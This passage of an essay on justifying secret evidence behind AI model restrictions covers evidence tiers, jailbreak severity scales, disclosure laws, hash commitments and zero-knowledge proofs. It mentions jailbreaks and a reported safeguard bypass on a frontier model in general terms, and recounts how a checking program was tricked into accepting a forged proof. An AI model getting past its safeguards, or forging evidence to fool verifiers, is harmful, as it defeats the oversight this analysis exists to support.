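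The public would see a log entry with the level of disclosure, the review date, the categories of withheld material and the names of the people who signed. Naming the signatories lets critics question them and puts their reputations at stake. It can also reveal more than intended. If two of the signatories are virologists, for example, the restricted capability probably involves biology rather than software.

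The log does not include the committee's account of the threat, so readers can see that a process took place but cannot judge its reasoning. A claim-status statement therefore also needs to give the claim, its status and the kind of evidence behind it. A developer can usually give these in general terms without publishing the rest of the template.

The evidence for the code is preliminary. In a pilot study of ten published papers on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue acceptable goals), Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The formula above gives an upper limit of 28% for the share of alignment papers that cite such a check, so independent checking is probably uncommon in the field. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations. Navaie coded the papers alone, and a larger study with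 a second coder is under way.

In a separate audit, raters scored eight papers against the eight principles with an agreement of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. People can evidently apply the scoring rules consistently, but the audit does not show that a committee using the restriction template would withhold the right material.

A company would also lack the outside pressure that the code assumes. Journals and funders can turn away a researcher who doesn't complete the template, but a developer needs nobody's approval to publish a blog post announcing that it won't release a model.

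### Limiting what secret evidence can support

The second proposal concerns how much weight a secret finding should carry. In May 2026, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues wrote *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, which asked the leading machine-learning conference to change its rules. They observed that researchers usually publish enough for others to repeat an ordinary result, such as an image-recognition score, but a claim that a powerful model is safe enough to release often comes with only a summary. The claims with the largest consequences are therefore often the hardest to reproduce.

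The paper uses Mythos Preview as an example. Outsiders had a public technical report, a risk assessment and independent evaluations, which the paper calls the most cooperative disclosure regime currently observable. Outsiders still could not reproduce the safety claims, because Anthropic had redacted key sections of the risk report and relied largely on its own methods.

Their solution sorts evidence into three tiers. Evidence is public if anyone can obtain the prompts, code and scoring rules needed to repeat the test, and it can support a claim in the ordinary way. Evidence is controlled if publishing it would be dangerous but qualified reviewers can examine it in private. It gives strong support with caveats, and the authors publish a summary and justify the redactions. Evidence is restricted if even confidential review is not feasible. Researchers may mention it as context, but it cannot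 justify a release or establish that a model is above or below a threshold.

Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "right-scaling" the claim, and illustrate it with an invented model called Frontier-7B. Its developer says the model stayed below a threshold for dangerous help on 2,400 secret prompts. A confidential panel examined the prompts and supported the claim with caveats, including that the automated judge disagreed with most human raters on about 8% of a sample. The developer also says that training raised the model's refusal rate on a public test from 71% to 94%, which anyone can check. It reports that 90 days of monitoring showed no escalation in incidents, but the reviewers could not examine those records, so the paper may mention them but may not use them to argue for release.

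Every paper would also list its safety claims and state, for each one, which version of the model the researchers tested, in what environment, with which safeguards and other components running, and how uncertain the claim is. These details matter equally in a refusal. A result from a model with its safeguards removed shows what the model can do, but it is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could get from the finished product.

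The paper anticipates the objection that companies can publish elsewhere, and replies that they submit important work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that a corporate report lacks. This answer is reasonable for research papers but weaker for refusals, because a developer doesn't need a conference's approval to keep a model to itself.

Under the strict rule, a developer could not establish "threshold reached" if no outsider can examine its evidence. It could still say that reaching the threshold "cannot be ruled out" and restrict the model. Whether that claim would justify the restriction depends on how much evidence a restriction needs.

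### Can a restriction rest on weaker evidence than a release?

Restricting a model is usually easier to reverse than releasing one. A developer can open access next month, but can't retrieve weights that people have downloaded or undo an attack. This suggests acting on weaker evidence when the action is a restriction, and a simple calculation shows by how much. If p is the chance that the claimed danger is real, H the harm that a restriction would then prevent, and C the cost of restricting, the restriction is worthwhile when:

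p × H > C, or p > C / H

Suppose H is $1 billion, nearly all of it in the first few weeks, before defenders have fixed the affected software, and the restriction costs users $2 million a day. An 18-day restriction costs $36 million, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real is above 3.6%. To release the model immediately, the developer should be more than 96.4% confident that the danger is not real. On these figures, immediate release therefore requires far more evidence than a short delay.

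The advantage shrinks with time. Restricting a model for a year costs $730 million but prevents little more harm than restricting it for the first few weeks, so the chance of danger would have to exceed 73% to justify it. A developer that restricts a model on thin evidence should expect to need better evidence each time it extends the restriction.

There are good arguments against any discount. The harm from a restriction falls mostly on people who had no say in it, and C must include attacks that defenders would have stopped with access to the model. A recall also does more harm per day than a delayed launch. And a developer that gains commercially from a restriction has an incentive to favor a low standard of evidence.

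Navaie describes the burden of proof in safety research as "sharply asymmetric and precautionary", but that passage is about people who claim that a system is safe. It does not justify exaggeration by people who claim that a system is dangerous. A developer can restrict a model because of a 5% chance of disaster, but should still write "cannot be ruled out", because "threshold reached" would be false. The developer should also set an earlier review date when the evidence is weaker.

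### Grading a jailbreak without describing it

Many restrictions depend on how badly a safeguard has failed, and the existence of a jailbreak is little evidence of that on its own. A contributor to AI Frontiers combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Few models would stay on the market if every jailbreak justified a recall.

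When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic complained that the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, based on four questions:

- Capability gain: how far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond tools that are already available?
- Breadth: how many different attacks does it help with?
- Ease of weaponisation: how much effort and skill with AI models does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
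- Discoverability: how easily can an attacker obtain the technique?

A fuller draft followed within weeks. Anthropic proposed adding up the four scores to give a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one before. Assessors may raise this level, for example if no quick fix is possible, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is at level 0.

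The comparison is with the tools available on the day of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before the flaw became public in December 2021 would have scored highly, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

The results in the Amazon report that preceded the Fable 5 recall would apparently also score zero on capability gain, the score that can end the assessment, because weaker models could produce them. Anthropic drafted the scale just after a dispute in which this was its best argument. The criterion is sensible, but an outside body should apply it.

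By November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had published version 1.0 of a similar scheme. Kumari's *Explained* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among its members. The scheme scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four components. Capability gain and scope measure how severe the jailbreak is, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely someone is to use it. The highest score for capability gain means the jailbroken model performs about as well as one with no safeguards.

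Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* notes that the scheme closely resembles Anthropic's draft, though it could not confirm that the company had contributed. The Forum was taking comments on the scheme until 21 December and advised people not to rely on it in the meantime.

Both versions share a weakness. If five companies release models with the same dangerous ability, a jailbreak of any one of them scores zero because it gives attackers nothing they can't get from the other four. The Forum warns that a score of zero does not mean there is no harm. A low score may show that restricting this one model would achieve little, but it does not show that the ability is safe to have in circulation.

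In a claim-status statement, a developer can use such a scale to publish the level and withhold the technique. The scores for how easy the technique is to find and to use are better left out until a fix is in place, because a rating of "easy" would encourage attackers to start looking. Under Anthropic's draft, explaining a jailbreak in full would also make it more severe by the developer's own measure, because a technique scores zero for discoverability when a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and the maximum when it is public.

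### What laws require when a company redacts

Several laws already require companies to account for what they leave out of safety documents, though none was written with unexplained refusals in mind.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and requires a report when a developer deploys a new frontier model. The developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

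That is close to the "what is withheld and why" field. The five-year rule also lets investigators later compare the justification with the redacted text, which a public notice doesn't allow. But the developer decides for itself what to redact and doesn't have to reconsider by any set date.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 let developers publish their safety protocols with "appropriate redactions" to protect, among other things, public safety and trade secrets. State officials could ask for a copy redacted only where federal law required it. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

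The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign it agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. The European Commission's AI Office receives the full documents, except for anything that national security law requires the company to remove. The code relies mainly on a regulator reading the withheld material, so it requires less public justification than SB 53.

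US securities law has the firmest deadlines. A rule the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in July 2023 requires listed companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that it would matter to a reasonable investor. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact, but it can leave out technical details whose disclosure would hamper its response.

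The company can delay the whole report only if the US Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a final 60 days for national security only, bringing the total to 120 days. Any further delay requires the SEC's approval.

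Under the SEC rule, someone other than the company decides whether secrecy is necessary, and the permission expires unless that person renews it. The AI rules lack both protections, which could be adapted to AI restrictions fairly easily. SB 53's model reports currently accompany deployment, so a developer that never deploys a model may not owe the public a report on it. None of these rules would have required the Commerce Department to explain the order against Fable 5.

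### A statement for the Fable 5 directive

The table shows a statement that could have accompanied that order on 12 June 2026. It uses only facts that are now public and marks where public information is missing.

| Field | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | Researchers have found a way past some of the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Separately, foreign military intelligence services might exploit Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. |
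| Status | Safeguard bypass: reported but unverified. Foreign exploitation: no status made public. |
| Kind of evidence | A report by Amazon researchers. Fable 5 identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. No evidence made public on foreign exploitation. |
| Who has checked it | Officials consulted the National Security Agency. No agency has said publicly that it reproduced the bypass before the order. |
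| What is withheld and why | The prompts that produced the bypass and details of the flaws, because they could help attackers. |
| Who is affected | All foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's older models remain available. |
| Review date | None announced. |
| Appeal route | Anthropic may apply for a licence. No other route announced. |

The reason in the "what is withheld" row is inferred, because officials did not give one. Customers and members of Congress would have learned considerably more from the rest of the statement than from the label "national security", and publishing it would have carried little risk. Once Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off for everyone, nobody could use the statement to attack it. Attackers might have tried similar tricks on other companies' models, but they would have learned only that a bypass existed.

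Writing the claim down also exposes a gap in the government's case. A way past Fable 5's safeguards could not have been the reason for taking Mythos 5 away from partners who already had its cyber abilities. The order needed a separate justification for Mythos 5, such as the fear of foreign exploitation, and the form makes it obvious that no evidence for it was given.

The government could have filled in the last two rows without revealing any evidence, for example by promising a review within 14 days, listing its conditions for lifting the order and naming an official to hear Anthropic's objections.

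A statement like this has to change as the evidence does. By 30 June Anthropic had confirmed the bypass, so the bypass entry should have read "confirmed", with a note that Anthropic itself had made the comparison with weaker models. It should also have recorded that, according to the company, the Commerce Department's testers had examined both the old and the new safeguards. The foreign-exploitation claim would have stayed the same, because nothing published in those 18 days settled it.

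### Whether a form can dress up opacity

A developer could fill in every field and disclose almost nothing. The claim might be "serious misuse risk", the status "cannot be ruled out", the evidence "internal testing" and the withheld material "sensitive details". This would look more responsible than silence but give readers no more useful information. Busy readers may also accept something that only looks like an explanation, as people in the photocopier experiment did when the favour was small.

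Navaie sees the same danger in the research code, where a documented exception could become a cover for selective openness. The proposed remedies include spot audits, a lottery that picks claims for independent verification, digital fingerprints of the underlying files and a public channel for corrections. These make an empty entry riskier, but somebody must have the authority to carry out the audits.

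Even without an auditor, a fixed form makes evasion easier to see. When officials explain a decision through anonymous interviews, each can offer a different reason and nobody has to withdraw the last one. Critics can quote a published claim later, and a blank review date is easier to notice in a table than in a press release. Readers should treat an entry as blank if it could accompany any other company's refusal unchanged. They should do the same with "cannot be ruled out" if a developer gives every model that status, because it then doesn't distinguish one model from another.

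This form of statement is much weaker against a developer that lies about evidence nobody else has seen. A company that ran 20 tests could write that it had run 200, and every entry would still look specific. Readers could catch the lie only if an outsider had examined the test records, or if the company had committed to those records before it knew which number it would want to report.

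## Cryptographic methods for vouching for withheld evidence

A company can commit itself to secret test records by publishing a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file. Anthropic's researchers did this for the secret vulnerability reports behind the Mythos Preview announcement. Once the company releases the file, readers can use the hash to check that it is the same one. To check a claim while the file stays secret, they need a zero-knowledge proof, which is harder to build correctly.

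### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length. SHA-3-512, which Anthropic uses, always produces 512 bits. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file.

To commit to a secret report, its author takes six steps:

1. Write the report and save it as a file.
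2. Add a long random value to the file.
3. Compute the hash of the whole file.
4. Publish the hash and keep the file secret.
5. Release the file later, including the random value.
6. Let readers compute the hash themselves and compare it with the published one.

A commitment is binding if the author can't produce a different file that matches the published hash. With SHA-3-512, finding two files with the same hash would take about 2^256 attempts, far more than any computer could make. A commitment is hiding if readers can't learn anything about the file from the hash.

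The random value in step 2 keeps the commitment hiding. Suppose a developer hashes one of the five status words from the claim-status statement, such as "threshold reached", without it. A reader can hash all five and see which one matches. A six-digit number is barely safer, because an ordinary laptop can hash all million possibilities in about a second. If the developer adds 256 random bits, the reader must also guess those, which is impossible in practice.

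Commitments are most useful when a developer makes them before knowing the results. The developer could publish a hash of its test plan, including the number of attempts and the scoring rules, and then a hash of each record as testing proceeds. It could still invent records, but it would have to invent them in advance, and an outsider could spot-check them. If 20 of 200 records are fake, an outsider who picks 20 at random has an 89% chance of picking at least one fake, but would still have to recognise it.

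Governments could use commitments too. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department could have published a hash of a memo setting out its reasons for the order against Claude Fable 5. The hash would have revealed nothing to attackers, and investigators who later obtained the memo could have compared it with the reasons officials gave after the order.

### Anthropic's disclosure ledger

In May 2026 Anthropic opened a public ledger of hashes for flaws that its Claude models had found in open-source software. By 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries, each the SHA-3-512 hash of one finding's details. The ledger shows more about a finding as that finding moves towards publication.

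| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has not yet told the maintainer | The hash and a commitment date |
| The maintainer has the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
| The disclosure window has closed | Also the finding's identifier, the affected project and the type of bug, with a page of details |
| Anthropic has withdrawn the entry before revealing it | The hash and commitment date, struck through |

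An attacker who reads an early entry learns that another flaw exists but not which software contains it. Severity ratings become public before project names do, so outsiders can see how many serious findings are pending.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check an entry once the details are public. The reader downloads the original file, computes its hash and compares the result with the ledger. The file follows strict formatting rules, because one extra space would change the hash. It contains the finding's description, its location, the steps for reproducing it and the severity ratings at the time. If an outside firm later revises its rating, the page shows the new rating and the original.

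Anthropic's list of fields for this file does not include a separate random value. The commitments probably still hide the file's contents, because an attacker would have to guess the exact wording of a long technical report, several timestamps and the hash of a demonstration program. But a file with many blank fields would be easier to guess, and adding a random value would remove the doubt with almost no extra work.

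The dashboard also reports how far the findings have progressed.

| Stage by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Total reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
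| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

The total reported to maintainers had more than tripled since 22 May, when Anthropic put it at 1,596. Nearly two thirds of the reports went out without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic warns that these unreviewed reports may include false positives, so the 94.2% rate doesn't apply to them.

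### What a hash cannot show

A hash doesn't show that a report is true, because a company can hash a false one just as easily. The evidence that Anthropic's findings are real comes from the six firms that reviewed them and the maintainers who fixed the flaws. The firms are better placed than Anthropic to judge, but Anthropic hired them. The 94.2% of findings they confirmed as real includes duplicates of known flaws and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, although it lags because patches take time.

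A hash also doesn't show how severe a finding is. Claude and the outside firms gave the same severity rating to 88.0% of the 1,868 findings that the dashboard compares, but they agreed on only 170 (56%) of the 302 that Claude rated critical. The firms lowered most of the others by one level, to high. Anthropic says the firms' ratings tend to be lower because they take account of each project's own severity rules. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who reviewed the ledger about three weeks after its launch, objected that it gave no underlying measurements to explain any of the ratings (*Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*).

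Readers also can't tell from a list of hashes whether the list is complete. Garrity noticed that the list omitted CVE-2026-4747, but outsiders could spot this gap only because Anthropic had already described the flaw in public. The November dashboard includes the flaw. However, the dashboard covers only open-source software, while Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also applies to closed-source software that the company has permission to test.

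The number of hashes also doesn't equal the number of flaws, because editing a finding can create a new entry, and two reports of the same bug in different words have unrelated hashes. In November, three of the dashboard's totals fell, including the total reported to maintainers, largely because Anthropic discovered that many reported findings were duplicates of its other findings, which nobody could have detected from the hashes.

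An author can also cheat by committing to several answers and revealing only the one that turns out to be right. Anthropic makes this harder by keeping every hash in the ledger and marking withdrawn entries. Readers can count the withdrawn entries, but they can't see what was in an entry that Anthropic withdrew before revealing it.

The commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records, and the company says a date can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. If a rival published a flaw on 1 June, a dishonest company could write its own report on 2 June, hash it and date the entry in May. Someone with a copy of the ledger from 1 June could show that the entry wasn't there, but without such a copy the listed date proves nothing. A company can prevent this dispute by sending each hash, on the day it computes it, to an outside service that records the date.

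This could matter for deciding who found a flaw first. Garrity found several entries in which the patch appeared to predate Anthropic's report to the maintainer. The maintainer or another researcher may have found those flaws independently. In an OpenSSL case that Garrity mentions, AISLE had supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the flaw.

A commitment also has little value if the author never opens it. When Garrity reviewed the ledger, ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline and remained secret, and 168 more were due within a month. Garrity also pointed out that the policy was unclear. Anthropic promised details after 90 days or a patch, whichever came first, in one passage, but described a 45-day wait after a patch in another. Anthropic kept updating the dashboard, which by November was on its fortieth revision and displayed many more public identifiers. Readers still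 need a fixed date for each entry to know when the company is late.

### Proving a claim without revealing the evidence

Readers can check a hash commitment only after the secret is revealed, but a zero-knowledge proof lets them check a statement immediately while the secret stays hidden. The person making the claim is called the prover, and the person checking it is the verifier. A good proof system lets an honest prover convince the verifier, makes it practically impossible to prove a false statement, and reveals nothing except that the statement is true.

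The security company Trail of Bits gives a simple example in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*. A program takes two secret numbers and adds them. The prover runs it on 2 and 3 and publishes the answer, 5, with a proof that the program ran correctly. The verifier can be sure the two numbers add up to 5, but can't tell whether they were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

Google used this kind of proof in March 2026 for a result about breaking encryption. Bitcoin, Ethereum and much of the internet's security rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, which is secure because ordinary computers can't solve the underlying mathematical problem in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could solve it with Shor's 1994 algorithm. No such machine exists yet, so researchers estimate how large it would have to be.

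*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reported that the attack needs far fewer resources than previously thought. One version needs at most 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) and 90 million Toffoli gates (elementary operations that largely determine how long the attack takes). The other needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. Either would fit on a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous estimate. If the machine did half the work in advance, it could recover a private key in roughly 9 to 12 minutes. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might be able to redirect a payment while it was still pending.

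The paper gave these totals but withheld the circuits, the detailed sequences of operations that achieve them. Google's team had published such circuits before, but this time they argued that the details could help attackers. They published the totals to warn cryptocurrency developers not to delay switching to encryption that resists quantum computers. They compared their decision to coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which allows longer embargoes for flaws that are hard to fix.

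Publishing the totals without any support would also have risked causing panic, since people hold cryptocurrencies partly because they trust the system. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026), Babbush and Neven said that Google had consulted the US government and chosen a zero-knowledge proof so that others could verify the estimates. They urged other research teams to do the same.

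### How Google's proof worked

The proof covers one step of the attack, called point addition, which accounts for most of the cost. The team wrote a program that tests a secret circuit for this step:

1. The program computes the circuit's SHA-256 hash, which Google publishes as a commitment.
2. It uses the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 test inputs that look random.
3. It simulates the circuit on every input and stops if any answer is wrong.
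4. It counts the qubits and gates and checks that they are within the published limits.

Google ran the program on a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a simulated computer that produces a proof of what it has run. Anyone can check the proof with software that Google released. Ordinary computers usually can't simulate large quantum circuits, but they can simulate these because point addition is a conventional calculation and Google built the circuits from operations that are easy to simulate.

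Generating the inputs from the circuit makes it hard to choose easy tests. If Google had altered the circuit to suit one set of inputs, the program would have produced a different set. A cheat could still make small changes to a bad circuit and rerun the tests until one version got lucky, which is why the program uses so many. A circuit that is wrong on 1% of inputs has about a 1% chance of passing 459 tests, so roughly a hundred attempts would be enough. Its chance of passing 9,024 is:

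(1 − 0.01)^9,024 ≈ 1 in 2^130

No cheat could make enough attempts to overcome those odds. A verifier therefore learns that Google has a circuit that matches the published hash, is within the stated size limits and gives correct answers on at least 99% of inputs. The verifier also learns two facts about the design, but Babbush and colleagues said both were common in earlier work and would not surprise an expert.

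The consultancy Symbolic Software points out in *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* that the proof covers point addition but not the full attack, which repeats that step 28 times. If each step went wrong 1% of the time, about a quarter of the runs would fail. That would only slow an attacker down, and the true error rate is probably much lower. Applying the Wilson formula from the previous section to 9,024 successes gives an upper limit of about 0.04% per step, or roughly 1% for the whole attack, provided Google did not search for a circuit that passed the tests by luck.

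The proof does not cover the estimate of 500,000 physical qubits, which assumes that engineers can keep error rates low on a machine far larger than any in existence. Symbolic Software still advised its clients to design new systems to resist quantum attacks, because acting too late could expose data permanently, while acting too early wastes some effort. But it warned that less credible groups might also start asking the public to trust a proof without seeing the evidence.

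### Why the gate counts differ

The paper gives gate counts for the whole attack, while its proof gives much smaller ones for a single step. A formula in the paper's appendix connects them:

Gates for the whole attack = (gates per step + 3 × 2^16) × 28

The attack handles two 256-bit numbers in 16-bit blocks, which would take 32 steps, but shortcuts reduce this to 28. Three searches of a lookup table with 2^16 (65,536) entries add about 197,000 gates to each step. The table shows the formula's results for both versions.

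| | Version with fewer qubits | Version with fewer gates |
|---|---|---|
| Toffoli gates in one step, from the proof | 2.7 million | 2.1 million |
| Toffoli gates in the whole attack, from the formula | 81 million | 64 million |
| Published limit for the whole attack | 90 million | 70 million |
| Logical qubits for one step, from the proof | 1,175 | 1,425 |
| Logical qubits for the whole attack | 1,191 | 1,441 |
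| Published limit on logical qubits | 1,200 | 1,450 |

The number of qubits barely changes because each step reuses the same ones, and selecting from the table takes 16 more. The published limits for the whole attack are therefore consistent with the proof and leave some margin.

### The forged proof

About two weeks after Google's announcement, Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits forged a proof of an apparently better circuit, and Google's software accepted it as valid. The circuit supposedly used 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million total operations and no Toffoli gates. Google's circuits had limits of 17 million operations and at least 2.1 million Toffoli gates.

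Ryan had exploited software bugs in Google's testing program that made it undercount gates and accept operations that a quantum computer can't perform. He had made no advance in quantum computing, and his circuit really used about 6 million Toffoli gates. Specialists would have been suspicious of a count of zero, but Ryan could have claimed any number, and a forged proof of a modest improvement would have been much less suspicious.

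Google patched the program, and the paper's revised version of 15 April notes the fix. Trail of Bits said Google's scientific claims were unaffected. The bugs showed that someone could forge a proof, but did not show that Google had done so. Until the patch, anyone relying on the proof alone had weaker evidence than they thought.

Ryan found the bugs because Google had published the testing program and clear instructions for using it. A developer that withholds dangerous evidence can usually publish the code that checks it, and should invite outsiders to attack that code before anyone relies on the result. Trail of Bits described such proofs as moving trust rather than removing it. Readers no longer have to take the researchers' word for the result, but they do have to trust the testing program, the compiler that translated it and the proof system.

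In the revision, Google also changed how it calculated the circuits' hashes, so the published hashes changed. The paper says that the circuits are identical and that the old hashes still work with the old version of the software, but readers can't compare the two sets of circuits while the files are secret. An author who has to change a commitment should keep the original visible and explain the change, as Google did.

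### The open reproduction

André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, independently designed quantum circuits that need nearly the same resources as the ones Google withheld, and published them with working code. Craig Gidney, who co-wrote Google's paper and had found the original improvement, announced this on 1 June 2026, 63 days after the paper appeared. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), he confirmed that the key ideas were the same.

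*Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) reports two circuits, one with 1,192 qubits and about 2.4 million Toffoli gates per step, and another with 1,446 qubits and about 1.9 million. Both need around 1.5% more qubits than Google's equivalents but fewer gates. Schrottenloher puts the saving in gates at 6.5% to 10%, and the counts for a single step imply slightly more. The circuits gave correct answers on 10,000 random inputs. By the formula above, the whole attack would take about 72 million gates with the first circuit or 58 million with the second.

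The proof had not leaked anything. Gidney wrote that the Google team had given away the main idea four months before the announcement, in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. That paper described a more efficient way to multiply numbers, and multiplication is the part of point addition that uses the most resources. The team knew that a reader could connect the two, and Gidney "didn't expect the proofs to survive the year".

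The announcement may have helped as well. Gidney noted that claiming to have a secret solution attracts attention, especially in a field as small as quantum computing, and that knowing a problem has a solution can make it easier to solve. These are the attention and idea hazards that Bostrom described. Gidney also worried that a proof identifies who has the secret, so criminals or hostile governments would know whom to threaten.

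It is hard to say how much the announcement sped up the reproduction. Gidney had found the improvement about ten months earlier, and apparently nobody outside Google published an equivalent in that time. But Schrottenloher was already an expert in the field and had co-written a paper on reducing the qubits needed for the same kind of attack. Other researchers might have reached the result soon anyway.

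In the cost model for secrecy, withholding the circuits gained at most 63 days, but replacing the vulnerable encryption will take years. Google's target for its migration is 2029. No quantum computer could have run the attack during those 63 days, so the secrecy almost certainly prevented no thefts. Gidney concluded that the benefits were negligible and that researchers "should just publish openly".

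Marin Ivezic, who runs a quantum consultancy, argued similarly in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) that hiding a circuit while publishing its resource requirements is a contradiction in a field that builds on shared techniques. His argument is persuasive here because most of the circuit's ingredients were already public. It applies less well to secrets that outsiders can't assemble from published papers, such as a model's weights.

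Unlike the proof, publication also lets researchers check Schrottenloher's circuits for mistakes and improve on them, and it gives defenders confirmation from a second team. Trail of Bits had pointed out that a proof can persuade people to patch a flaw but does not replace eventual publication, because defenders often need the technical details. A developer that uses a zero-knowledge proof should still set a date or condition for releasing the evidence.

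### Which claims about AI could be proved this way

Google could prove its claim because a program could test the circuit and recognise a correct answer. A developer could prove some claims about dangerous AI capabilities the same way.

| Claim | Could a program check it? |
|---|---|
| A secret input breaks into a particular version of a program | Yes, by running that version in a simulated computer |
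| A model answered 80% of a secret test correctly | In principle, if the answers are fixed and the prover can afford to run the model inside the proof |
| A secret prompt gets a model past its safeguards | Partly, because another program would have to judge whether the answer is harmful |
| No prompt gets past the safeguards | No, because testers can try only a sample of prompts |
| The model would help a novice make a biological weapon | No, because the answer depends on what people can do in a laboratory |
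| Releasing the model would cause more attacks than it prevents | No, because the answer depends on how attackers and defenders respond |

Software exploits are the most promising use. Researchers had already suggested using zero-knowledge proofs to show that a flaw exists, but according to Babbush and colleagues, earlier demonstrations seem to have used publicly known flaws. Anthropic could in principle have proved in April that it had a working attack on a particular browser. The proof would have kept the method secret but revealed which browser it was, because verifiers must know what software the attack was tested on. To reveal less, the company could have proved only that the attack worked on at least one of 50 listed products.

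Such a proof would show only that Anthropic had a working attack, not that Mythos Preview had found the flaw without human help, which was the claim that mattered for restricting the model. To prove that claim, the company would have to make a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights and prove that running the model with those weights produced the attack.

Proving a model's test score with the method Google used would take an extremely large amount of computation. Google's testing program ran for billions of processor cycles. Even a model the size of GPT-2 needs around 3 billion arithmetic operations to produce a single word, and current models are far larger and write thousands of words while attempting an attack. Specialised techniques may reduce the computation required, but the proof would still cover only the test that the developer chose, so a developer could just as easily prove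 a high score on an easy test.

Whether a restriction is justified often depends on claims that a program can't check. Someone has to judge how much a model adds to what attackers can already do, how likely they are to use it and how quickly defenders could respond. In the dispute over Fable 5, a proof could have shown that the exploit code in Amazon's report worked, but not whether the bypass could have led to something worse. Amazon could not have generated a proof of Fable 5's computation because Anthropic held the weights, and even a proof from Anthropic would have covered only the prompts someone had tried.

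## Review by people allowed to see the evidence

A qualified person who sees the secret evidence can try to judge how much a model would help attackers, which a program can't do. A confidential reviewer is an outside person or body that examines the withheld material and publishes only a conclusion. The bird flu board did this when its members read the unpublished manuscripts and issued advice. Outside security firms do similar work on Anthropic's reports of software flaws, although Anthropic publishes the results.

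The value of a review depends heavily on whether the company or someone independent picks the reviewer, whether the reviewer sees all the evidence or only a selection, and whether the company can cut passages from the report or block it. It also depends on how much the public is told, which may be a long document or a single sentence. In the Fable 5 dispute, the public heard what US government testers thought of the model's safeguards only from Anthropic, the company responsible for those safeguards.

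### What a confirmation is worth

In the earlier example, an observer who knew only that a developer had refused to release a model put the chance of danger at 43%. A competent reviewer who examines the evidence might report danger 90% of the time when it is real and 10% of the time when it is not. Out of 100 restricted models, about 43 would be dangerous, and the reviewer would report danger in about 39 of those and in about 6 of the 57 harmless ones. If the reviewer reports danger, the observer should raise the estimate to about 87%. If the reviewer examines the evidence and does not report danger, the estimate should fall to about 8%.

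These figures apply only if the reviewer reaches an independent judgement. A reviewer who is short of time or financially dependent on the developer may sometimes just repeat the developer's conclusion. The table shows how quickly such repetition reduces the value of a confirmation.

| How often the reviewer repeats the developer | Chance of confirming a real danger | Chance of confirming a false one | Chance of danger after a confirmation |
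|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 90% | 10% | 87% |
| One time in five | 92% | 28% | 71% |
| Half the time | 95% | 55% | 56% |
| Four times in five | 98% | 82% | 47% |
| Always | 100% | 100% | 43% |

A developer can also weaken a confirmation by hiding other reviews. Suppose it secretly commissions three independent reviews and publishes only one that agrees with it. Even if the danger is not real, at least one of the three would confirm the danger 27% of the time, so the published confirmation raises the observer's estimate of the probability that the danger is real to only about 73%. Announcing each review before it starts prevents this, because outsiders will notice if one never appears.

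### The UK tests of Mythos Preview

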